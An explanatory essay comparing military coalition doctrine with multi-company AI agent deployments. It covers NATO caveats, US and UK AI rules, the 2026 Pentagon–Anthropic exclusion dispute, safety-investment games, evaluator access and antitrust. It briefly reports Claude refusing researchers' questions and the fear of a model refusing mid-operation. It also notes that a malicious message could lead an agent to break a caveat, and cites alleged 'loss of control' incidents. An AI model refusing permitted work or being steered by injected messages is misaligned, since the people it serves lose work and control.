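NATO records each nation's agreement to use a doctrine separately from the doctrine itself. The letter at the front of NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2019) states that the nations on its standardisation board approved the text, and that STANAG 2490 records their agreement to use it. The British edition adds the UK's own national elements to the shared text. Ratification is therefore specific to each nation, and the same text may apply in full to one ally and with an exception to another.

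The US military also has a stopgap, the joint doctrine note, which is a "short-term, bridging solution" for a possible gap in doctrine. A note takes less work than a full publication, and revising a full publication notionally takes 300 days. But a note is neither authoritative nor approved doctrine, so it has less force than an interim standard that companies write into a contract.

### The US rule for choosing between doctrines

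Joint Publication 3-16 contains a short rule for US commanders who serve in a multinational command. As a procedure, it works like this:

1. **Has the United States ratified the multinational doctrine?** If so, follow it.
2. **If not, evaluate the multinational command's doctrine and procedures.** The commander starts from the coalition's text, even though the US never approved it.
3. **Is that text applicable, and consistent with US law, regulations and doctrine?** If so, follow it.

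The rule doesn't cover the case where the answer to the third question is no, but US doctrine presumably applies. The publication is only official advice, and the commander's judgement is "paramount in all situations".

The third step gives the United States a lot of discretion. It tests whether a procedure is consistent with US doctrine as well as US law, so a commander could reject a lawful and sensible procedure simply because US forces do it differently.

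The 2019 text also contradicts itself. The preface tells commanders to follow ratified doctrine and makes no exception for conflicts, but the first chapter advises US forces to comply with US joint doctrine if NATO's conflicts with it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff appear to have settled the matter in their November 2025 manual, whose model preface for new publications tells commanders to follow ratified doctrine "unless they conflict with this guidance". National doctrine would then prevail even over a text the US has ratified. Ratification should reveal most conflicts beforehand, but it now gives allies less assurance than the word suggests.

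The 2019 text of Joint Publication 3-16 may have been amended, so the edition is worth checking before citing the rule. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart from March 2025, still lists the publication as current, but it links to a file with "ch1" in its name, which suggests an amended version. Opening the file requires a US military access card. The Army issued its own manual, *The Army in Multinational Operations*, in July 2024, but a joint publication normally takes precedence over a single service's text if the two conflict.

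A company could use the same three steps, replacing America's law and safety rules with its own. But a civil contract also needs a rule for deciding which text takes precedence when two companies each insist on their own.

### How a coalition chooses a lead nation and what the lead supplies

A lead nation provides the command framework for a coalition, and often the procedures too. The white paper of 2000 assumes that an international authority such as the United Nations will approve the operation and either designate a lead or accept a volunteer. It gives several criteria:

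- the political will to take on the task;
- the ability to plan and command the operation;
- enough influence to keep the coalition together;
- acceptability to the other members and, usually, to the countries in the region.

Acceptability to partners matters most in choosing a lead nation. The country that sends the most troops is an obvious candidate, but the coalition is likely to fail if the partners won't accept that country as leader or it can't hold them together. Ties to the region can help, but a country with close links to one side of a conflict may not seem impartial.

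The lead normally supplies the commander, the overall organisation of the force, the planning system and the communications structure. Other members can take charge of particular functions, such as logistics. The lead drafts a concept and tests it with the partners' liaison officers, and then the nations approve it. The lead's planners fill in the details, and the nations review and approve the resulting plan and write supporting plans for their own forces.

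In the paper that sets out the concept, the Multinational Interoperability Council thought a coalition could use much of the lead nation's standard procedures but would do better to develop its own, in simple language. The least desirable arrangement is a parallel command, in which no single commander has charge of the whole force. Joint Publication 3-16 also advises against it.

Command of a coalition can pass from one country to another. During 2010, officers from Singapore, South Korea, Turkey and Pakistan took turns commanding a naval task force against Somali pirates. Joint Publication 3-16 credits ships from 25 nations with defeating the pirates, but only in a short illustrative box with no comparison, and merchant ships were also improving their own protection at the time. The case is better evidence that command can rotate than that any shared procedure caused the success.

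### National caveats and rules of engagement

A nation that joins a coalition rarely gives up command of its forces. It usually grants the coalition commander operational control, the authority to direct those forces for particular missions. It also keeps a second chain of command to its own government. That government may hold a veto and can impose national caveats, which limit how its forces or systems may be used. The US president can also end American participation at any time.

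Rules of engagement specify when and how troops may use force. Coalition members try to agree on common rules, but each also brings its own. The white paper treats the coalition's prohibitions and permissions differently. Every contingent must adopt the prohibitions in full, but it doesn't have to adopt all the permissions. If *C* is the set of actions the coalition permits and *N* the set one nation permits its own forces, that nation's troops may take only the actions in

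*C* ∩ *N*,

the actions that appear in both sets. A nation can make its own troops' rules stricter than the coalition's, but not looser.

Some members of a coalition, for example, may have renounced anti-personnel landmines by treaty while others have not. A member that has renounced them can't lay mines even if the coalition allows it. Its government also has to tell its troops whether they may accept support from a partner that uses mines. The white paper requires clear national guidance for cases like this. It also notes that the European Convention on Human Rights affects the use of lethal force outside self-defence by many European forces.

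AI makes such caveats harder to follow, because a soldier can usually see a minefield on a map but may not know how a partner produced a list of targets. Suppose one nation bars its forces from attacking targets that only software has identified, and a partner sends it coordinates with no record of whether an analyst checked them. The receiving officer can't tell whether the caveat applies, so the partners would have to label each target with its origin and the checks it has passed.

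Caveats are also useful only if the other members know about them. The Multinational Interoperability Council considered it essential for neighbouring forces to understand one another's rules of engagement, because a wrong guess about how a partner will react can lead to troops firing on their own side. A commander who knows each contingent's rules can also give it tasks that those rules permit.

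### How France recorded its disagreement

The six nations couldn't agree on every sentence of the white paper, so they published it with two French reservations. Numerals mark the disputed passages, and the reservations appear after the summary and again in the endnotes.

France first objected to the claim that a coalition could get its mandate from the UN Security Council "or a similarly authoritative body". It wanted the text to name only the United Nations, there and everywhere else the point came up. France also objected to the definition of a lead nation because it thought several nations might share the lead, for example with one in charge of strategy and another of operations. Its replacement definition added the words "or group of Lead Nations". The paper acknowledges that shared leadership is possible but doesn't explore it.

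Unlike vague compromise wording, this method lets readers see which words are in dispute, who objects and what that party would prefer. It also let the other five nations keep their text without requiring France to pretend to agree with it.

The white paper was not official policy, so it could leave the disagreements unresolved, but companies that run a live service have to resolve theirs. If the assistant's company rejects the lender's definition of "withdrawn", it must also specify in its reservation which definition applies to an application that passes between them. Otherwise the lender's agent might keep processing a loan that the buyer's assistant treats as cancelled. Reservations also reduce the text that the companies share. If five companies each reserve a different clause in a 20-clause text, only 15 clauses remain common to all.

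### NATO's AI principles and the missing certificate

NATO adopted its first AI strategy in October 2021, with six principles for responsible use:

- lawfulness: people develop and use AI in line with national and international law;
- responsibility and accountability: identifiable people answer for it;
- explainability and traceability: people can understand and review how it works;
- reliability: it has defined uses, and developers test it for them;
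- governability: people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off;
- bias mitigation: developers and users try to reduce unwanted bias.

The principles give the allies a common vocabulary, but they don't specify how reliable a system must be or who decides when to switch it off, so two allies could accept all six principles and still build incompatible controls.

In February 2023, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard to help companies and public bodies show that their projects complied with the principles. The board aimed to finish by the end of that year. In its revised AI strategy of July 2024, NATO still described a common approach to testing and evaluation as something to build. As of December 2026, it doesn't appear to have published the certification standard, although a restricted version may exist.

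In March 2025, NATO's communications agency bought Maven Smart System NATO from Palantir, a US data-analysis company, for use by Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's operations. NATO said it took only six months from stating its requirement to buying the system. The software combines information from many sources and uses AI to help staff with intelligence, planning and targeting. Palantir adapted it from a system that grew out of Project Maven, a US programme started in 2017 to analyse drone video.

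NATO has published no detailed rules specific to Maven on which uses need human approval. The public framework consists of the 2021 principles, the alliance's general doctrine, and whatever laws and caveats each ally applies to its own people. Internal instructions may well be more precise, but NATO has published no certificate that an ally could cite to show the system meets the principles.

Allies that borrow software can also borrow the doctrine built into it. A system built for US forces may contain American target categories or approval sequences, and users may follow them without anyone formally deciding to adopt US procedures. NATO's version could have changed these features. An ally would need to inspect the settings and workflow to find out, because the alliance's general principles don't cover those details.

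### US and UK defence rules on AI

The allies' national rules are more detailed than NATO's but differ in what they cover. The main US text on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the defence department revised in January 2023. The UK set out its policy in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), and in November 2024 turned it into instructions for defence staff, published as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936.

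| | US Directive 3000.09 | UK policy and JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems | AI across defence, including weapons, planning tools and office systems |
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | "Context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets |
| Approval | Senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use | Named senior officers are responsible for AI in their organisations; riskier projects need higher approval |
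| Exceptions | Some defensive systems skip the senior review; a waiver is possible in urgent need | Effort and level of approval depend on the risk |

The phrases about the human role are similar. Both leave the details to context, and neither requires a person to approve every strike. A British and an American official could agree on the wording and later find that one expected an operator to confirm each target, while the other thought it enough to limit an attack's area and duration.

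The difference in scope may matter more for software like Maven. A tool that ranks possible targets for a person to consider isn't necessarily a weapon system, so it could fall outside the US directive, though other US rules would apply. JSP 936 would cover it as AI used in defence. If the US led a joint project and applied only its weapons directive, British staff would still have to complete their own assessment.

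### What the AUKUS trials shared

Australia, the UK and the US have tested closer cooperation through AUKUS, their security partnership. In April 2023 they flew drones from different countries as a single group at Upavon in England, using AI to search for and track military vehicles. According to the British government, they exchanged AI models and retrained some of them during the flight. In a later trial in South Australia, they tested how robotic vehicles coped with attacks on their communications and navigation.

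Australia, the UK and the US shared models, aircraft, test sites and results, but their public accounts don't describe a safety certificate that all three would accept. Each country also conducts its own legal reviews of new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires Australia and the UK to do this. The US isn't a party to the protocol and reviews weapons under its own policy.

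Exchanging models makes separate assurance harder. If Australia approves a British model and an American team retrains it in flight the same day, the approval may no longer apply to the model in use. The Upavon trial involved finding and tracking vehicles, so it may not have required a weapons review. A system that chose targets for an attack would need a rule on which changes require a new national approval. Companies face the same question whenever a supplier updates a model that their partners have already tested.

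### The US defence department and Anthropic

The partners in a coalition or trial are governments, and each can set its own limits. In 2026 the US defence department and Anthropic clashed over whether a private supplier could also set limits.

Claude was already running in classified US military systems. In January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into the department's AI contracts. These terms let the department use a model for anything the law allows, and the supplier can't add stricter limits. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Al Jazeera and Reuters, recounts that in February Anthropic refused Hegseth's request to drop two restrictions, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

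On 3 March, Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the supply chain for contracts with the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. He relied on two laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic challenged the decision under each law in a different court and won one of the two cases.

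| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the department, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Must the supplier have hostile intent? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
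| Effect | Permanent injunction against the designation | Exclusion remains in force |

The courts worked from the same basic facts but disagreed about the department's motive. The California judge found "unlawful retaliation" and no meaningful threat to national security, Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The appeals court concluded that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and that the company's public statements on AI safety played no part, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

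The department's practical argument was that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. As evidence, it cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's claim that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The majority found the concern reasonable. The dissenting judge thought that FASCSA, like the other law, required malicious intent.

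Some of the evidence was weak. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. But the court didn't rely on that claim. It reasoned that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, so the company's choices could affect what the model would do for the department. The same is true of any company that trains a model, whether or not it publishes restrictions.

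The most important point for other suppliers may be that the court let the department treat a developer's attempt to restrict the use of its model as a supply-chain risk, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Other American companies could face the same treatment if their terms conflict with what the government considers operationally necessary.

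Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the department's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably hear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). As of early December, the court doesn't appear to have ruled on the request, and the exclusion stands.

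In a coalition, a commander whose partner's troops can't do a task normally gives it to someone else. The department could in principle have done the same, using Claude for permitted work and another model for the rest. It argued that no less restrictive measure would do, and the appeals court accepted this. Commanders can plan around a national caveat more easily if they know about it beforehand, whereas a model may refuse mid-task without warning. But Anthropic had stated its two main limits openly, so the department could have planned around those.

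The dispute also affects companies that never deal with Anthropic directly, such as a defence contractor whose scheduling agent comes from a small firm that built it on Claude. According to Mondaq, contractors have no duty to remove Anthropic products until a contracting officer instructs them to in writing. But such an instruction could disable part of a joint system at short notice. Partners that hope to sell to the department can check their inventory for affected models, and should test a replacement before they need it.

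### Costs of borrowing one member's doctrine

Borrowing doctrine is fast because the lead nation already has manuals, trained staff and a working command system. It also avoids confusion, since everyone can look up the same procedure and knows which commander is in charge. For an operation that has to start within weeks, this may be better than a fairer text that arrives too late. This view rests mainly on the judgement of experienced officers. Neither Joint Publication 3-16 nor the white paper compares coalitions that borrowed doctrine with similar ones that wrote their own.

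The other members bear most of the burden. The lead benefits from setting the rules and can keep its usual methods while its partners retrain. Its procedures are written for its own equipment, staff structure and law. A smaller partner may lack the specialists that a procedure requires, or may find that a routine American step is illegal for its own troops. Caveats protect that partner, but each one complicates the commander's plan. Liaison officers can resolve many misunderstandings, though the white paper warns that coalitions usually need more liaison officers than military units have.

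Companies can copy some of this. In a joint loan service, the lender could supply the basic procedure and the assistant's company could handle customer consent, much as one coalition member might run logistics. Each company could list its caveats before launch. For example, the assistant's company might forbid its agent to share a buyer's health information even if the lender's rules allow it. The lender's agent would then need a way to finish or reject the application without that information.

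In other respects the comparison fails:

- **Leaving.** A government can usually withdraw its forces when it chooses. A company that leaves early may breach its contract and owe damages, and the customers' unfinished loans remain.
- **Authority.** A coalition's lead may have a UN mandate and has to be politically acceptable to the other members. A large technology company may become the lead simply because its partners can't afford to lose it.
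- **Judgement.** Military doctrine is for trained people, who can recognise when a rule doesn't fit and ask a superior. An agent may apply an unsuitable instruction to hundreds of applications before anyone notices.
- **Change.** An infantry battalion doesn't acquire new habits overnight. A supplier can update a model between one day and the next, and a caveat that the old version obeyed may fail in the new one.
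- **Law.** Armed forces work under the law of armed conflict and their governments' orders. Companies have duties to customers under consumer, privacy and competition law, which they can't set aside by agreeing to follow a partner's procedures.

The difference in judgement most directly affects how companies should write a caveat. A military caveat can be a sentence that an officer interprets. For software agents, the companies also need a control that enforces the caveat, such as a filter that blocks health data before it leaves the assistant's system. If the rule appears only in the agent's instructions, a misunderstanding or a malicious message could lead the agent to break it.

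## Why parties under-invest in safety or resist a common rule

The assistant's company pays for the filter that keeps a buyer's health data out of the loan application, but the lender also benefits, because it never holds data it shouldn't have. In much of the safety work in a joint deployment, one company pays and several benefit, so the companies may spend too little, even though each would be better off if all of them spent more. Two simple games help explain why this happens and why the remedy isn't always the same.

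### Two games among three developers

Suppose three developers supply agents to the same loan service. Each decides privately whether to spend one unit of money, say $100,000, on safety.

In the free-rider game, every developer that spends makes the service a little safer for all three. Each developer receives a benefit equal to twice the fraction of developers that spend, whether or not it spends itself. When *k* of the other two spend, a developer nets 2(*k* + 1)/3 − 1 if it spends and 2*k*/3 if it doesn't.

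| Others who spend | Result if it spends | Result if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.33 | 0 |
| One | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Both | 1 | 1.33 |

A developer that spends 1 on safety gets back only two-thirds of it, so it is 0.33 better off not spending, however many of the others spend. As a result, nobody spends and each gets 0, although each would get 1 if all three spent. Knowing that the others will spend doesn't change a developer's incentive.

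In the weakest-link game, each developer receives 2 if all three spend and nothing otherwise. A lone defector now gets 0 instead of 1, so no developer has a reason to cheat on partners who comply. But if even one partner fails to spend, the others waste their money. "All spend" and "none spend" are both stable, meaning no developer can gain by changing its choice alone.

Which of the two results occurs depends on how much the developers trust each other. If a developer thinks that each of the other two will comply with probability *p*, independently of the other, its expected payoff from spending is 2*p*² − 1, which is positive only when *p* exceeds √0.5, or about 0.71. With five parties the condition is 2*p*⁴ > 1, so *p* must exceed 0.84, and with ten parties it must exceed 0.93. A developer that is 80% sure of each partner should therefore spend in a group of three but not in a group of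 five. If the other parties instead always comply or fail together, perhaps because one auditor checks them all, a probability above 0.5 is enough in a group of any size.

Two economics papers from the early 1980s examine why people contribute too little to a shared result. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), Jack Hirshleifer imagined an island where each owner builds a stretch of the sea wall and the lowest stretch determines whether everyone floods. He found that people neglect goods that depend on the smallest contribution less than they neglect goods that depend on the sum of all contributions. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) considers a team whose members share all their output and can't observe one another's effort. No way of dividing the output gives every member a reason to do the efficient amount of work. Holmström's remedy was an outsider who takes the money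 if the team's total falls short.

Developers could copy this with a deposit. If each developer in the free-rider game deposits more than 0.33 and loses it unless all three spend, a lone defector does worse than it would by complying, so "all spend" becomes stable. "None spend" is still stable, so the deposit turns the free-rider game into a weakest-link game. If the lender also runs the test, it shouldn't keep forfeited deposits, because it would profit when its partners fail.

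### When to use penalties and when to use assurance

Overcoming the free-rider problem takes a penalty or reward worth more than 0.33 to each developer. If an auditor would catch only one defector in four, the penalty has to exceed 1.33. Larger groups need larger penalties because each party's share of the benefit is smaller. With five parties, the penalty has to exceed 0.6 even if every defector is caught.

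Repeated dealings can also sustain compliance. Suppose the developers choose again every month, can see what the others did, and all permanently stop spending on safety after any defection. A defector gains 0.33 once and loses 1 in every later month. Complying is then the better choice as long as the chance of another month is at least 25%. A partner that expects to leave soon, or that can hide what it did, lacks this reason to comply.

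In a weakest-link problem, the parties mainly need evidence that the others are complying, such as shared logs, a joint test or a right to inspect. A penalty also helps. In a group of three, a fine of 0.33 for not spending lowers the required confidence from 0.71 to 0.58.

The hazards in the loan example include both kinds. A common definition of "income" is useful only if all the companies apply it, and a forged message can get in through any company that doesn't check senders. With these hazards, a company mostly wants to know that its partners have done their part. Research into new attacks is closer to the free-rider game, since each finding helps everyone and any one company can let the others do the work. Sharing the credit bureau's capacity is also a free-rider problem, as was fishing in the GovSim simulations.

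Laboratory evidence fits the arithmetic on group size. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports an experiment in which each player's earnings depended on the lowest effort that anyone in the group chose. Groups of 14 to 16 people soon fell to the lowest effort level, while most pairs that stayed together reached the highest. The players were students with small sums at stake, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of group size than about how companies behave.

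In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams that each want to finish a powerful AI first and can gain speed by skimping on safety. In their model, the danger increased with the number of teams and with how much they knew about one another's capabilities. Partners that want assurance should therefore exchange evidence of compliance, but they don't need to reveal how far ahead or behind they are.

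*Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) compares ways to sanction developers in a similar race, using a model in which successful strategies spread through a population of developers. Sanctioning everyone who took risks sometimes suppressed innovation that would have benefited society. Results were better when developers could choose whether to make a binding promise and faced sanctions only for breaking it. This result supports the kind of agreement that partners in a joint deployment would sign, though the model assumes that someone can detect and punish a broken promise.

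### Liability, insurance and procurement

Courts can impose penalties that partners would not agree to among themselves. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The claim is unproven, but a developer that expects such suits has more reason to spend on prevention.

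Liability works less well when several companies contribute to the harm, because it is hard to attribute responsibility among them. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "problem of many hands". In many places, an injured person can collect the whole loss from any company that shares responsibility, so claimants pursue whichever one has money, and that company is left to recover what it can from the rest.

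Suppose the assistant comes from a start-up with $200,000 in assets. A $100,000 precaution would cut the chance of a $3 million loss from 10% to 5%. This would save the partners $150,000 on average, so they should want it. But the start-up can't lose more than $200,000, so the precaution saves it only $10,000 on average. It will probably skip the precaution and leave the lender exposed to the other $2.8 million.

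The lender could pay the $100,000 for the precaution itself, which would reduce its expected loss by $140,000. It could also require the start-up to insure the full $3 million. If the insurer charged exactly the expected loss, spending $100,000 on the precaution would cut the start-up's premium from $300,000 to $150,000. The agreement has to require the insurance, because a company with few assets gains little by insuring losses it could never pay.

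This works only if the insurer can tell whether the precaution is in place and prices the policy accordingly. With a flat premium, insurance could make the start-up more careless. Insurers also need loss records, which are sparse for systems this new, and they dislike risks that produce many claims at once, such as a faulty update to a model that runs several partners' agents. The partners should read the exclusions before they rely on a policy.

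Procurement can change the incentives before anything goes wrong. Faveri and colleagues class purchasing requirements, along with taxes and grants, under a government's "power of the purse", which rewards or discourages behaviour without imposing a direct legal duty. In the free-rider game, a contract worth an extra 0.5 to each developer that spends would make spending worthwhile. Private buyers can do the same. If the lender buys only from suppliers that pass its joint test, those that fail lose the sale without anyone having to go to court.

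A buyer's leverage depends on its size, so a mid-sized lender may have little over a frontier developer. A large buyer may want something other than safety, as the US defence department did when it excluded Anthropic.

### Whose rule, and who admits to an accident

Companies can agree that they need a common rule and still fail to adopt one, because each prefers its own version. Suppose the lender and the assistant's company would each save $100,000 by sharing a format for audit records, whichever format they chose. Adopting the lender's format would cost the assistant's company $40,000, and adopting that company's format would cost the lender $60,000.

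| Format | Lender's gain | Assistant's company's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| Assistant's | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| No common format | 0 | 0 |

Both companies would do better with either format than with none, but each may hold out for its own and lose months of savings. To avoid this, they can decide which format to use separately from how to split its cost. The lender's format is cheaper overall, so the companies could adopt it and have the lender pay $20,000 towards the change, which leaves each with $80,000. Each has a reason to exaggerate its own costs, so an outside engineer should estimate them. If neither company will accept the other's format at any price, they can use a published one.

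It is harder to get companies to report incidents. A company that reports an accident helps its partners avoid the same one, but it may lose customers, reveal trade secrets and give evidence to people who want to sue it. This makes reporting a free-rider problem in which the harm to the reporting company is unusually large. The California suit may increase that harm, since a count of 80 incidents is more damaging than a count of one.

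The concern about trade secrets also affects outside reviewers. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what such reviewers could publish. To judge a model's risks, an evaluator may need information that the company regards as valuable property.

Employees may hold back too. OpenAI dismissed three in October and, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that account. Outsiders can't easily tell which side is right, but the dismissals could make staff more cautious even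 if they don't know either.

Partners can make concealment cost more than disclosure. If a report would cost a company $50,000 in lost business and there is a 20% chance that the others would otherwise find out, being caught has to cost more than $250,000. The partners can also agree to make reporting less costly. Companies might send technical details to a neutral recipient, who removes names and commercial information before passing on the lesson, much as NASA does with confidential reports from US pilots. The partners can promise not to use a prompt report against the company that made it, except to recover the customer's loss. Such a promise doesn't bind regulators or courts, so a company's lawyers will still want to review the report before it is sent.

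### The September 2026 pledges

Appeals to developers' goodwill have had little effect on the race between them. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to pause their training runs for six months. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that tens of thousands of people signed the appeal but no laboratory paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

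People disagree about which game the developers are playing. Felstead quotes Amanda Askell and colleagues, who described a race in which each developer believes it gains by defecting. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) made the same comparison. A prisoner's dilemma is in effect the free-rider game with two players. But Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so too. A company that means this is in a weakest-link game, and verification might be enough to get it to slow down. Its rivals may have other preferences. Felstead also thinks each laboratory might believe it is more careful than the rest and decide to keep going, in which case even perfect verification wouldn't be enough.

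On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". The first of its three steps, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, was to place independent evaluators inside frontier companies, with continuing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to that step without waiting for its rivals. On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it.

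Anthropic was the first developer to act. Six days after the essay, its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced a partnership in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the firm that will evaluate it and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that METR staff had begun to receive employee-like access.

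OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November, 65 days after the pledge. OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main arrangement | Six METR staff with company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Six Apollo staff for four months; Transluce staff for six weeks; METR to study the largest reinforcement learning run |
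| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Scope agreed with each assessor; Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No veto over METR's findings; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | Apollo will publish two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential details, and Apollo can explain the effect |
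| Weaker arrangements | SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks, needs approval to publish | Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Critics don't accept that OpenAI has matched the pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise", though as a dismissed employee he isn't a neutral witness. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI accepted that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

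OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but judges that it falls short of Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord and didn't mention the September pledge.

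Both companies have let outsiders see material they would rather keep private, so the free-rider game's prediction that neither would contribute anything is too pessimistic here. Each probably gained something for itself by doing so, such as a better reputation after the summer's incidents or a stronger position if the government regulates. The weakest-link game doesn't fit perfectly either, because Anthropic went ahead with the deeper access when its rival had only made a promise.

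The companies quickly matched each other on the announcement, which took little effort and was visible to everyone. They still differ on access, which takes more effort and is harder for the public to judge. OpenAI may simply be earlier in the same process, since Anthropic's talks with METR were also difficult until shortly before the agreement. Two companies over less than three months are too little evidence to tell.

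Nobody had defined "employee-like access" before promising it, which creates a practical problem for partners. If the assistant's company promises to match the lender's safety testing, the agreement should state how many tests the company will run, on which version of the system, by what date, and who will see the results. Otherwise each company can claim to have kept its word while doing quite different amounts of work.

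### What competition law allows rivals to agree

Penalties and verification both require agreements between the companies, and the law limits what competitors may agree to. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most of them under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms. But they condemn a few kinds whatever the justification, including agreements between rivals to fix prices or limit output.

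Many partners in a joint deployment aren't rivals. The lender buys from its model supplier and doesn't compete with the company behind the buyer's assistant, so their shared safety terms are usually unlikely to cause much trouble under competition law. That law matters more when two model developers supply agents to the same service, or when several lenders adopt one set of conditions for admitting assistants.

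A joint pause is the hardest case. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which would work like this:

1. Testers examine frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models.
4. The developers investigate the capability and find ways to contain it.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

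If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract to pause together is much riskier, because a court could treat it as a plain limit on output. A middle option is for each developer to contract separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend than a joint contract, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

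The commitments, notices, verification and penalties that make a pause credible in the two games also prove that an agreement exists, which can expose the companies to antitrust liability. Safety may not be an adequate defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A court might be more lenient where the danger is catastrophic and falls on people outside the transaction, but a company could be in litigation for years before finding out, and could owe triple damages if it lost.

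The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a new lawsuit alleging that leading AI developers coordinated to slow technological progress, so the antitrust risk of coordinating is not only theoretical.

US officials have been more relaxed about narrower cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their statements from September 2026. Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust work, suggested that existing law could allow laboratories to coordinate on safety, and offered to meet any that had concerns. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed exchanges of technical cybersecurity threat data were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

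Applied to a joint deployment, the line probably falls roughly here:

| What rivals might agree | Likely risk in the US |
|---|---|
| Exchange attack signatures, vulnerabilities and incident reports, without commercial details | Low |
| Test their combined agents together, with no more sharing than the test needs | Usually low |
| Require the same identity check from every agent that enters the service | Moderate if it shuts out smaller competitors without good reason |
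| Hold back new models until all of them have passed a test | High |
| Exchange prices, customer lists or release plans | High, and unnecessary for safety |

The companies can further reduce their risk under competition law by writing down the safety purpose, keeping sales staff out of the meetings and leaving each company free to set stricter rules. A court could still rule against them, and other countries have their own laws.

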